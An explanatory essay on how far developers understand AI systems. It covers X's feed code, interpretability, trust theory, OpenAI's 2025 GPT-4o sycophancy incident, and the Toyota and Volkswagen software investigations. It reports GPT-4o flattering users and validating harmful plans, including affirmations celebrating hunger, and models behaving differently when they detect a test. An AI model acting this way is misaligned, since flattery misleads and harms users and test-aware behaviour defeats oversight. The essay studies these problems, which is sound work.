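# Do developers understand the AI products they ship well enough to justify users' trust?

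## What developers know about an AI product, and when trust in it is justified

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. A training program, rather than a person, sets the numbers used in that arithmetic, called weights, by adjusting them until the network's outputs score well on some measure. Chatbots, social media feeds and driverless cars depend on such networks, as do some systems that help doctors and lenders make decisions about people. Developers can say how they trained a network and how it performed in tests, but they usually cannot explain in detail why it produced one output and not another. People disagree about whether this should trouble users, partly because they mean different things by "understand" and "trust".

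### What people write and what training produces

Much of an AI product is ordinary source code, instructions that programmers write and any trained person can read line by line. Some of this code defines the neural network's architecture (how many layers it has and how they connect), and some runs the training. Developers also select the training data, mostly by choosing sources and filters, because there is too much to read. They choose the objective, the score that training should improve. For a language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, the first objective is to predict the next piece of a text. Later rounds of training reward answers that people or other models rate highly. After training, developers write standing instructions for the network in plain language and build software around it, including filters on what goes in and comes out, a store of past conversations, and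 the screen the user sees.

The weights, by contrast, start as random numbers. The training program runs a batch of examples through the network, measures the error, and calculates a small change to each weight that would reduce the error. A weight *w* becomes *w* − η(∂*L*/∂*w*), where *L* is the error, ∂*L*/∂*w* is how fast the error grows as *w* grows, and η is a small step size. The program repeats this many times. The result is a working network, but no document explains what a particular weight is for.

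Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. His April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* compares training an AI model to growing a plant. Developers set the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, much as a gardener chooses the species, the water and the trellis. The mechanisms inside the model then "emerge organically from these ingredients".

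A company can publish a model's code without its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, or the reverse. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) distinguishes open-weight models, which are released with their weights, from fully open-source models, which also come with source code and training data. The social network X did something less common when it published a lot of code but withheld the weights.

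### X's feed: published code, missing weights

On 31 March 2023, Twitter (now X) released much of the source code for "For You", its default feed. Its owner, Elon Musk, said outsiders would be able to "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) examined how far the code lets them do so.

Twitter described the system in a blog post at the time. For each request, the software gathered about 1,500 candidate posts from hundreds of millions. A neural network with about 48 million weights took in thousands of facts about each candidate and put out ten probabilities, such as the chance that this viewer would like the post or reply to it. A formula then multiplied each probability by a fixed number and added up the results:

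score = (*m*₁ × *p*₁) + (*m*₂ × *p*₂) + … + (*m*₁₀ × *p*₁₀)

X's engineers also call the multipliers *m* "weights", but people set them, and they are separate from the learned numbers inside the network. According to figures that Bekavac and Mayer cite, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. The following example uses invented probabilities and a multiplier of 1 for likes, and it leaves out the other eight terms. A post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.10 + 27 × 0.01 = 0.37. A post with a 20% chance of a like but only a 0.2% chance of a reply scores about 0.25, so it appears lower in the feed even though it is more likely to get a like.

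Anyone can check that sum, but why the network gave one post a 1% chance of a reply and the other 0.2% depends on its 48 million weights, which Twitter did not release. Within weeks, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan pointed out in an article for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the code does not specify how to rank posts, because models learn that from records of what users did before. He thought Twitter could not publish those models without violating users' privacy. The multipliers were not in the code either, because engineers change them often, so Twitter had to publish them separately.

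Narayanan also noticed that the code did reveal a rule that multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by between two and four. Narayanan warned that subscribers did not necessarily reach two to four times as many people as a result, because reach depends on how users react to what they see and how the system then responds. Even someone who understood the rule would need an experiment on live users to measure its effect.

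Bekavac and Mayer audited the same repository after a September 2025 update, when it held roughly 615,000 lines. They traced each decision in the finished feed back to whatever produced it, rather than reading all the code, and in 13 places they reached something X had not published. The ranking models were missing, as were the live values of 30 multipliers, which were all set to zero in the public version. Some rules were fully readable, such as one that drops posts more than 48 hours old. For others, the code showed what the rule did but not how strongly X applied it. For example, a reply from an account the viewer does not follow has its score cut by a quarter twice, to 0.5625 of the original, unless X has changed those settings on its own servers. X's language model, Grok, can also label posts as spam or low quality, using criteria that do not appear in the published code.

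In January 2026 X published a rewritten system in a new repository. In its description of the May update, X (2026) said it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature", meaning every signal a programmer had picked as relevant. A network based on Grok now uses the user's history of likes, replies and shares to predict about fifteen actions, from liking a post to blocking its author. The final formula is still the same kind of weighted sum. X included a small two-layer sample model so that outsiders could run the code.

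X published a larger release on 13 August. It made the public codebase 10 to 15 times bigger and included the multipliers that X had withheld in January, according to a TechCrunch report excerpted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. The release still seems to leave out the trained weights of the live ranking network. *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous guide to the repository, lists them among the omissions, but no more reliable source confirms this.

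X has therefore published more of its code over time, even as that code determines less of what the system does. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, objected to this in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). Some of the complaints in that article have been out of date since August, but Thickstun's main one still applies. As decisions move into neural networks, the public loses sight of how they are made, and X's own engineers lose their understanding of them. Publishing the live weights would give outsiders the same access as those engineers, but both groups would still have difficulty understanding the decisions.

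### Has anyone read the logic?

X's feed still has a good deal of readable code around the neural network. A chatbot's answers depend far more on the weights, and people discussing chatbots say that humans have read the logic of hardly any AI product. Amodei comes close to this when he writes that developers "do not understand how our own AI creations work" and that this is essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. In *Behind the Curtain*, their September column for the news site Axios, VandeHei and Allen (2026) say that nobody writes these systems line by line and that every leading AI company now has a team whose job is to find out what its own models are doing.

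Outsiders rarely read source code. Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits, only one of which inspected source code directly. The review covers published research, so it doesn't measure how carefully companies read their own code.

The developer of a chatbot can look inside its network, though a customer who only exchanges text with it cannot. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also inspect its weights and activations, which are how strongly each computing unit, or neuron, responds to a given input. *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain* (Henry, 2026), a blog post by a self-described armchair researcher, distinguishes the claim that nobody can look inside the network, which is false, from the complaint that nobody fully understands what is there. Researchers can also intervene in the network. Anthropic once turned up the internal pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge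 in a version of Claude, and Amodei recalls that the model then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

The claim could also mean that nobody has inspected every part, which is true of large models. A person inspecting one weight a second would need about 31,700 years to get through a trillion weights. Inspecting a million lines of source code, at an assumed 200 lines an hour, would take 5,000 hours, or two and a half working years.

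Weights are harder to understand than code because a single weight has no meaning on its own. Its contribution depends on the input and the other weights around it, whereas "drop posts older than 48 hours" means the same thing wherever it appears. The difficulty is not the amount of reading. Twitter's 2023 ranking network had only 48 million weights, which one person could read in about eighteen months of nonstop work. The 615,000 lines in X's repository would take about 3,075 hours, or about eighteen months of ordinary working days. A small team could do either. Reading the code would give them a long list of rules, some unused and some missing their settings, but they would learn almost nothing from reading the weights.

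For that reason, researchers look for larger patterns rather than reading the numbers one by one. This field, called interpretability, tries to explain a network's behaviour from its weights and activations. According to Amodei, researchers first found that some single neurons responded to a recognisable thing, but most responded to an incoherent mixture of words and ideas, because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. They then found a way to identify combinations of neurons that each corresponded to one idea, and used other AI models to label them. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model from 2024, Anthropic found over 30 million such combinations, which it calls features. Amodei suspects that even a small model has a billion or more. The company Goodfire has since studied, neuron by neuron, how much of a model people can read this way.

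The most important gap in developers' understanding is that they can explain only some of their products' behaviour. Researchers have traced some of it step by step. In Amodei's example, a model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, and Texas together with "capital" activates Austin. Anthropic had found only a small number of these chains, by hand, and expected there to be millions. Amodei said in 2025 that developers had no precise explanation for most individual outputs, such as why a model chose one word over another when summarising a financial document.

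### Grades of understanding

A developer who has only tested a product can say how it behaved on the test inputs and can expect similar behaviour on similar inputs. This knowledge can be very useful. Even with the source code available, no other kind would have answered Narayanan's question about subscribers' reach.

Tests are weakest at detecting deception. Amodei compares this to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which may produce an informative answer but not one that anyone should depend on. A related worry is test awareness, a model's recognition that it may be under evaluation. This is a serious problem for tests of what a model chooses to do, since the model may act differently when it recognises a test. But a model that solves a hard equation in a test can solve it, even if it recognises the test. Henry therefore goes too far in claiming that if a model can tell when it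 is being tested and acts differently, no number of passed tests proves anything.

A developer learns more by explaining why a product behaves as it does, because an explanation also covers cases that no one has tried. For example, a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas may reach "Austin" by first identifying Texas. If it does, replacing its internal representation of Texas with that of California should change the answer to "Sacramento", and a researcher can check whether this happens. But an explanation of how a model answers geography questions may reveal nothing about how it answers medical ones.

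With a complete account of everything a model does, a developer could rule out a behaviour rather than merely fail to find it in tests. No one has such an account of any large model, and inspecting every part probably would not be enough to produce one. Henry points out that biologists mapped all 302 neurons of a worm in the 1980s and still argue about how it works. Amodei concedes that people understand many systems, including economies and the human brain, in principle but not in detail. People rely on both every day, so a complete account cannot be a condition of all reasonable trust.

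### When trust is justified

The philosophers Katherine Hawley and Jonathan Tallant treat trust as a belief that someone will keep a particular commitment. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) applies this idea to AI. It calls the commitment a contract, which need not be stated. A person trusts an AI model to keep a contract if they believe it can and accept the risk that it won't, so trust is possible only when something could go wrong for the user.

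The question "do you trust this product?" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what the product is trusted to do. In Jacovi and Miller's example of a credit-scoring model, the loan officer relies on it to identify people who will default, while an applicant who has a choice relies on it not to refuse a loan they deserve. The model might identify defaulters reliably and still refuse deserving applicants. The contract also covers the circumstances of use, since a model that reads medical samples reliably may fail on patients unlike those in its training data.

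Jacovi and Miller give another, less obvious example. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and is right half the time, no better than a coin flip. It is useless if its mistakes are random, but if it is nearly always right about one group of cases and nearly always wrong about another, a user who knows which is which can rely on it for the first group. The model's accuracy is the same in both situations, but in the second the user can anticipate its errors, and an explanation of the model may make that possible.

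People also trust things for bad reasons. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) reports the common view that trust should depend on how trustworthy the system actually is. Jacovi and Miller turn this into a test. Trust is warranted if making the product better or worse at keeping the contract would change how much the user trusts it. Someone who trusts a diagnostic program because its screens look professional would still trust it if an engineer secretly damaged the model, so that trust is unwarranted even if the program is good. "Justified trust", meaning reliance based on good evidence, is nearly the same thing, because good evidence would have been different if the product had been worse.

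Whether trust in X's feed is justified depends on the contract, meaning what the user trusts the feed to do. A user might trust it to keep out posts from accounts they have blocked. The published code contains a filter that does this, and reading it is good evidence, although outsiders cannot confirm that X runs the published code. A user might also trust the feed not to favour one side in politics because X publishes its code. This trust fails Jacovi and Miller's test, because X could retrain the ranking network to tilt heavily without changing the published code. Evidence on political tilt has come from the feed's outputs. Bekavac and Mayer cite Twitter's own study, which found that the feed amplified the mainstream right more than the left in six of seven countries. Such a study can establish that a tilt exists without showing where in the system it arises.

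Jacovi and Miller distinguish two sources of warranted trust. The first is the product's reasoning, when the user follows how it reaches a decision and finds that such decisions should be made that way. The second is its behaviour, as when patients trust a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. Trust based on behaviour does not require anyone to understand the inside of the product. The driverless-car company Waymo relies heavily on an argument from behaviour when it points to its safety record.

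Users can base their trust on a product's reasoning only if they can judge that reasoning. A person who doesn't know how a radiologist should read a scan cannot judge whether a program reads it properly, however clear the explanation. Explanations can also mislead. Jacovi and Miller cite an experiment in which even data scientists, who had some grasp of the mathematics, came to trust models more than they should have. Most users will therefore depend on what a product has done or on an expert who has examined it, and if they depend on an expert, they must also decide whether to trust that expert.

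Trust based on a product's behaviour is only as justified as the evaluation behind it. According to Jacovi and Miller, the test cases must resemble the ones users will bring, conditions must not change much afterwards, and the score must measure what the user cares about. A high score on factual questions, for example, measures how well a chatbot answers questions of that sort, but it is very little evidence of whether the chatbot will agree with a bad plan because the user seems fond of it.

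## The ChatGPT update of April 2025: a fault found after release

In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, the language model behind OpenAI's ChatGPT at the time, made the chatbot much more inclined to agree with bad plans and flatter the people who proposed them. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday its staff could see that the model was not behaving as they intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to reduce the effect. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of OpenAI's two accounts of what happened.

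Researchers call this fault sycophancy. In its second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admits that the model was validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions as well as flattering users. Users soon complained. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, describes a test reported by Bloomberg in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger at the request of a user pretending to have an eating disorder.

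### How a reward for approval can produce flattery

Each update to GPT-4o repeated the later part of its training. The model first learned to imitate good answers from people or other models. Then, in reinforcement learning, it wrote answers to prompts, OpenAI's system scored them, and the training program adjusted the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combined several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the answer. OpenAI decided how much each signal counted, much as X's engineers set the multipliers in their ranking formula, but OpenAI's choices affect users only through the weights that training produces.

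The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used newer data and its memory of a user's past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI gave no figures, but an invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a user asks about putting their savings into a friend's restaurant, and the score is

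score = main signal + *m* × user approval

A frank answer gets 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 for approval, and a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. If *m* is 0.25, the frank answer scores higher, at 0.925 to 0.825. The flattering answer scores higher once *m* passes 0.5. At 0.55, for example, it gets 1.095 and the frank answer gets 1.075. If *m* started at 0.25, three changes that each raised it by 0.1 would look harmless in separate tests and would favour flattery only when all three were combined.

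Real people reward agreement less consistently than this. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human choices between chatbot answers. In Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote on answers from different models, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 28.4% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 19.8%. The rest were ties. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in a second collection and only 1.5 in a third, which sampled people in five countries. Often the voters were favouring agreement with a user who was right. But when the user made a mistaken claim about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while people in the third collection slightly favoured the less agreeable one. ChatGPT's thumbs buttons probably resemble Chatbot Arena more than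 a designed survey.

In a separate experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model on scores from another AI rather than on those choices. The scores graded answers for qualities such as supportiveness. An AI also wrote the grading instructions, and although its prompt did not mention sycophancy, some of the instructions rewarded answers that "validate their views". After 1,000 training steps, models rewarded for these qualities agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, against 36.9% for models rewarded for the opposite qualities. That gap of 3 points was up from 0.3 after ten steps. The effect is modest, and the researchers had picked 20 qualities that seemed likely to produce it. With 20 random qualities, the results went in both directions.

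Their work also bears on memory, which OpenAI suspected of making sycophancy worse in some cases. Putting a short profile of an invented user just before that user's question increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models tested, by an average of 7 points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, a smaller relative of the model in the April update.

### The checks the update passed

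OpenAI tested the new model offline on fixed sets of prompts covering mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. The results were generally good, but no evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy. Some OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of that process.

The safety tests mostly checked whether a malicious user could get harmful help, and they also covered high-stakes questions about suicide and health. A model could pass them and still flatter an ordinary user about a poor business idea. OpenAI had some tests for deception and for hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), but it used these more to track progress than to block a release.

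OpenAI then ran a comparison test, or A/B test, on live users. It gave the new version to a small number of people and looked at their thumbs ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they used ChatGPT. A New York Times investigation, reprinted by Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reports that engineers made many candidate versions and tried a handful on users. Four employees told the New York Times that users preferred answers from the standout version, called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

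This test was badly suited to finding sycophancy, because people may like a sycophantic chatbot and return to it. The thumbs ratings had also been part of the training reward, so a good result partly showed that the model had learned to get high ratings.

A later experiment shows that users' ratings can reveal little about an assistant's accuracy. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model different system prompts and tested the resulting assistants with a simulated user who kept pressing for a wrong answer. The assistant told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the one told to agree. About 400 people then used the assistants to discuss policy questions or get feedback on emails. They rated the accurate assistant as less respectful and less satisfying than the other two, whose ratings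 did not differ significantly on these measures. These conversations did not test the assistants on facts, so participants may have had few chances to notice errors, and the same is true of many people who press a thumbs-up button.

The last check came closest to catching the fault. OpenAI's experts talk to each new model before release and judge how it feels to use, in what they call a "vibe check". Some felt that this model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in these trials and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. The Decoder, summarising the Times investigation, reports instead that the team responsible for the model's behaviour found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. The Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT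 Users Lost Touch with Reality*. In both accounts, managers relied on good numbers despite the unease of experienced people, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

### What OpenAI changed, and the evidence since

OpenAI promised to consider blocking a release over problems with a model's behaviour, including personality and deception, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B results looked good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it promised to publish known limitations with future updates.

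OpenAI also changed its training. For GPT-5, released that August, it scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists a sycophancy score of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's main model on a fixed set of prompts. In early tests on live users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. This is a large improvement by OpenAI's own measure, but OpenAI does not explain in the card whether the grader used in training also produced these results. If it did, the improvement may partly reflect the model learning to score well with that grader.

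Outside researchers have measured more recent models. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, wrote prompts about 349 factual claims, varying how strongly the user seemed to believe each one. AI judges estimated the user's apparent belief *v* and the belief *c* that the model's answer expressed, both as probabilities. For each claim, the researchers then fitted

log(*c* / (1 − *c*)) = α + β × log(*v* / (1 − *v*))

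The Pander Score is the average β multiplied by 100. A model unaffected by the user's opinion scores 0. If a model scores 20 and the user's apparent belief rises from 50% to 90%, the model's expressed belief rises from 50% to about 61%. The researchers screened out prompts that gave new evidence, since it is reasonable to change one's mind in response to it.

| Model (August 2026) | Score in conversation | Score when given a task |
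|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 28 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | 16 | 65 |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 14 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7 | 18 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 5 | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 1 | 19 |

All 18 models in the study deferred more when a user gave them a task than in conversation. A model that would dispute a health claim in conversation may put the same claim on a poster if asked to make one. Changing the AI judge barely alters the models' ranking, though it does alter the size of their scores. Botas and colleagues did not test GPT-4o, so their figures cannot show how much OpenAI has improved since April 2025. They also measured only deference about facts in single exchanges, not praise or emotional validation. Still, OpenAI's model was among the less deferential ones, and the wide spread between models suggests that developers have a good deal of control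 over this fault when they work on it.

OpenAI has also expanded its checks. In April 2025 it was studying emotional reliance but not testing for it before releases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes it among the tests that simulate long conversations with difficult users. The company also replays past conversations with a candidate model to see how often unwanted behaviour appears, a method it introduced in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The Decoder reported that, in tests on GPT-5 models, this method correctly predicted whether problems would become more or less common 92% of the time. It also found misbehaviour that other checks had missed. Real conversations are a better guide to ordinary use than prompts written for a test. But replaying a past conversation cannot show how the user would have reacted to the new answer, and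 in its first account OpenAI blamed the April failure partly on neglecting how conversations develop over time.

### Goblins

None of this prevented a stranger habit, the frequent mention of goblins, from spreading through several of OpenAI's models. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar with them. A safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" a few times asked colleagues to include it in their investigation, and they found that its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175%. The increase did not seem alarming until GPT-5.4, when users and staff noticed many more mentions.

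OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how the company found the cause. ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, and the one called "Nerdy" produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Per response, it mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the rest of ChatGPT. Staff then compared answers to the same training task with and without goblins or gremlins. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the reward for sounding nerdy scored the answers with these creatures higher.

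OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy personality was switched on, yet mentions of goblins rose at nearly the same rate when it was off. One likely reason is that the reward made goblins appear in more of the model's answers, and some of those answers were reused as training data. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to the system prompt of Codex, its coding tool. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, reproduces the instruction, which begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons".

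### Explaining a fault after release

OpenAI explained both faults by what it had rewarded in training. The evidence for the goblin explanation is stronger, because staff could compare the rewards for otherwise similar answers. For sycophancy, OpenAI offered an "early assessment", and neither of its 2025 accounts describes retraining the model without the thumbs signal to see whether the fault disappeared. The company did not report tracing either behaviour to particular weights or activations.

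This kind of explanation helps the developer identify which reward to change, but it does not show what else the model has learned from that reward. OpenAI found the raccoons and pigeons only by searching further.

An ordinary behavioural test could have caught the problem before the April release, though, so ignorance of the weights was not mainly to blame. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and Ethan Perez and colleagues had published tests for agreement with users' opinions in 2023. Some developers now also examine a model's activations before release, as Anthropic did with Claude in 2026. The goblins are a better reason to do this than the April update, because nobody would have thought to write a test for them.

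Ordinary software also ships with faults, and companies correct them after release. Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's second account to a good postmortem, the report engineers write after a system fails. The comparison is fair in several ways. Trying a new version on a few users first, watching it after launch and keeping the old version ready are standard practice in software. These steps don't require anyone to understand the model's weights, and together they limited most people's exposure to less than a week.

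A programmer who finds a faulty line of code can often change that line and leave the rest alone. OpenAI, however, had to withdraw the whole update, including whatever was good in it, and return to a March version that, according to The Decoder, also had problems with sycophancy. The fault was also harder to detect than an outage, which makes requests fail and error counts rise, because the sycophantic model did well on the measures OpenAI was watching. Users who rely on a developer to notice and withdraw bad updates are therefore better protected against faults that annoy people than against faults that people enjoy.

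## Toyota and Volkswagen: what experts learned by reading source code

Engineers who suspect a fault in ordinary software can search for the instructions that cause it. Two investigations of cars show how much such a search can reveal. After some Toyota drivers reported that their cars had sped up on their own, two teams of experts read the throttle software and reached different conclusions. Volkswagen's diesel cars met pollution limits in the laboratory but far exceeded them on the road, and researchers found the software logic that caused the difference.

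### Toyota: two teams, two conclusions

In a car with an electronic throttle, sensors measure the position of the accelerator pedal, software calculates how far to open the throttle, and a motor opens it. By early 2011 Toyota had recalled nearly 8 million vehicles in the United States because pedals could stick or floor mats could trap them. Congress wanted to know whether the electronics were also at fault, so the road safety regulator, NHTSA, brought in engineers from NASA. The whole study took 30 engineers ten months, according to Tech Briefs' *CodeSonar, Coverity Prevent, and Uno software*.

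The software team had about four of those months. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) describes how the team concentrated on the 2005 Camry, which had a consistently high rate of complaints. The team worked in offices that Toyota controlled and could not take the code away. Toyota's engineers met with the team several times a day, and the company flew in specialists to answer questions. The program had nearly 300,000 lines of code in about 2,800 files, and slightly more lines of comments, which were all in Japanese.

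NASA ran three tools that search code for suspicious patterns without running it, and found that each caught different things. It also used model checking, in which engineers write a simplified model of part of a program and a tool explores every sequence of events the model allows, including rare ones that ordinary tests miss. The team modeled the parts that read the sensors and drive the throttle motor. The only problems the team found this way depended on unrealistic delays, and it could not connect any of them to unintended acceleration.

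When the US Department of Transportation announced the results, its secretary, Ray LaHood, said there was "no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas". But according to the consultancy Safety Research & Strategies (2011), NASA had concluded only that the electronics were not the likely cause of large throttle openings, and it had mostly studied one of the many scenarios drivers described.

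The second team read the code for a lawsuit, *Bookout v. Toyota*. In 2007 a 76-year-old driver left an Oklahoma freeway, sped down the off-ramp and crashed. The driver was badly hurt and a passenger died. Toyota argued that the driver had pressed the wrong pedal. The plaintiffs hired Michael Barr, an engineer who specialises in software built into machines. Barr alone spent about 2,000 hours on the code and wrote an 800-page report, according to a press report in Middleboro Review's *Embedded Expert* (2013). Barr's slides for the jury, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, describe the team's access.

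| | NASA | Barr's team |
|---|---|---|
| Time with the code | About 4 months | About 18 months |
| Place | Offices controlled by Toyota | A secure room in Maryland |
| Vehicles | Mainly the 2005 Camry | Several models, from about 2002 to 2010 |
| Code of the second chip, which monitors the main one | Not provided | Read for 2005–2009 Camrys |

Barr's team also checked things that NASA had taken on trust. For example, NASA believed that the main processor's memory could detect and correct errors, but it couldn't. Toyota had told NASA that the program used at most 41% of its stack, the memory set aside for temporary data. Barr's team calculated 94% after including about 350 functions and the operating system's own use, which Toyota had left out. That left roughly 250 of 4,096 bytes free. A program that overruns its stack can overwrite other data.

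The team then worked out what such damage could do. The Camry's main processor ran 24 small programs, called tasks. One of them, known in public only as Task X, read the pedal and calculated how far to open the throttle, and another task moved the motor to match. A change to a single bit in the operating system's records could stop Task X. The motor task would then keep using the last number it had received, whatever the driver did with the accelerator. The main fail-safes were also part of Task X, so they would stop too. A check on the second chip could step in, but if the driver was already braking when Task X stopped, it acted only after the driver fully released the brake. In one vehicle test, a car with its cruise control set to 68 mph passed 90 mph, and no fail-safe acted for 30 seconds.

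Testing alone would have been unlikely to uncover all this. Each of the 24 tasks can be running or stopped, which gives 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) combinations. Testing each combination for one minute would take 32 years, and Barr points out that each task can also stop in thousands of different circumstances. The team learned from the code which combinations were worth testing.

This is good evidence of a dangerous design but much weaker evidence about the Oklahoma crash. The vehicle tests began with a task that had already stopped, so they could not show how often tasks stop on the road. Barr conceded that the team could not identify the specific defect "with 100% certainty", because restarting the car erased any trace of it. Barr argued that Task X was more likely than not to blame, relying also on an eyewitness who described the driver braking and on the absence of any mechanical fault.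 That was enough in a civil case, and the court ruled against Toyota on 24 October 2013 (Dunn, 2013, *Toyota's killer firmware*). Engineers have since disputed whether Task X caused the crash.

The two conclusions are therefore less contradictory than they sound. NASA looked for a software cause for four months and did not find one. Barr had more time, more of the code and a lower standard of proof to meet.

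### Volkswagen: software that looked for the test

Regulators usually test a car's emissions by driving it in place on rollers, following a published schedule of speeds. On 18 September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of selling cars that detected these tests and cut back their pollution controls the rest of the time. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

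*How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017) explains how the software did this. The researchers worked from the machine code that runs in the car, without ever having the source code. Volkswagen supplies the machine code to repair shops, and car enthusiasts trade it online. The researchers also had manuals from Bosch, which made the engine computer, that the same enthusiasts had obtained. The manuals contain a diagram of each function and the name of every signal.

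One of those signals was the "customer-specific acoustic condition", where the customer was Volkswagen. When it was on, the car ran in its cleaner mode. It came on as the engine started, under conditions that almost any car would meet, and stayed on until the software could rule out a test. To do so, the software tracked the time *t* since the car had started moving and the distance *d* it had covered. For each known test *i*, Volkswagen had set a lower and an upper limit, and the car was still a possible match as long as

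lowerᵢ(*t*) ≤ *d* ≤ upperᵢ(*t*)

The main American city test covers 11 miles in 31 minutes, so a car that has gone 25 miles in that time cannot be taking it. Once the car had strayed outside the limits for every test, the signal switched off and the pollution controls changed. Wrongly treating a car as under test did Volkswagen little harm, since the car just ran clean for longer. Some versions from December 2014, when California's regulators were already investigating Volkswagen, also checked whether the driver had turned the steering wheel more than 20 degrees, which nobody does during a test on rollers.

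Contag and colleagues wrote a program, CurveDiff, to look for this logic in other versions of the software. It searched for places where the code looked up two different curves at the same moment and compared both results with a third number. It then extracted the curves and checked whether any official test fitted between them. They tried CurveDiff on 963 versions and could analyse 924, which took under two minutes each on average. It found the logic in 406 of the 924 (44%), and in 333 of those at least one of the test profiles was active.

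CurveDiff would have missed a different mechanism, which the researchers found by hand in the software of the Fiat 500X. It cleaned out the car's nitrogen oxide trap less often once the engine had run for 26 minutes and 40 seconds, about as long as an official test. Reading the code also didn't settle who was responsible. Contag and colleagues found strong evidence that Bosch had written both mechanisms and that the carmakers had switched them on, but the details of those business relationships were not public.

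Others have continued this work. Chaos Computer Club's *10 years of Dieselgate* (2025) describes a talk about examining the software of dozens of engine computers. More often than not, courts agreed that the suspicious logic found in the software was a defeat device, the legal term for software or equipment that weakens pollution controls in normal driving.

### What makes code auditable

People had labelled the parts of these programs, which helped investigators work out where to look. In Toyota's code, the prefix "s2t_" marked a variable as a signed two-byte number for use in one place only. Some labels were misleading. Volkswagen's test detector was called an "acoustic condition", whereas Fiat's software had one set of rules labelled "homologation", meaning official approval, and another labelled "real driving". The Bosch manuals were dated, so the researchers could see that Volkswagen's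 check had no driving profiles in 2005, five in 2007 and seven in 2009.

Code is also easier to understand when a reader can study one part without understanding the rest. The manuals listed every subsystem that used the acoustic signal, so the researchers could follow it from fuel injection to exhaust treatment. Toyota's program was far more tangled. It had more than 11,000 global variables, which are numbers that any part of the program can read or change. Philip Koopman, another expert witness in the Bookout trial, testified that the academic standard is zero and that five or ten would be fine in practice, according to Safety Research & Strategies (2013).

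Barr also measured how complicated each function was by counting its decisions and adding one. A function that returns the larger of two numbers contains one decision, so it scores 2. In the Camry's code, 67 functions scored over 50, a level that Barr calls untestable. The function that calculated the throttle angle scored over 100.

Programmers can also follow rules that make it easier to prove how a program will behave. For example, a function that calls itself may use more stack memory with each call. NASA says avoiding such functions is standard in safety-critical software, and without them a tool can normally determine the most stack memory the program will need. Toyota's code contained some, so its engineers had to argue for a limit they could otherwise have proved.

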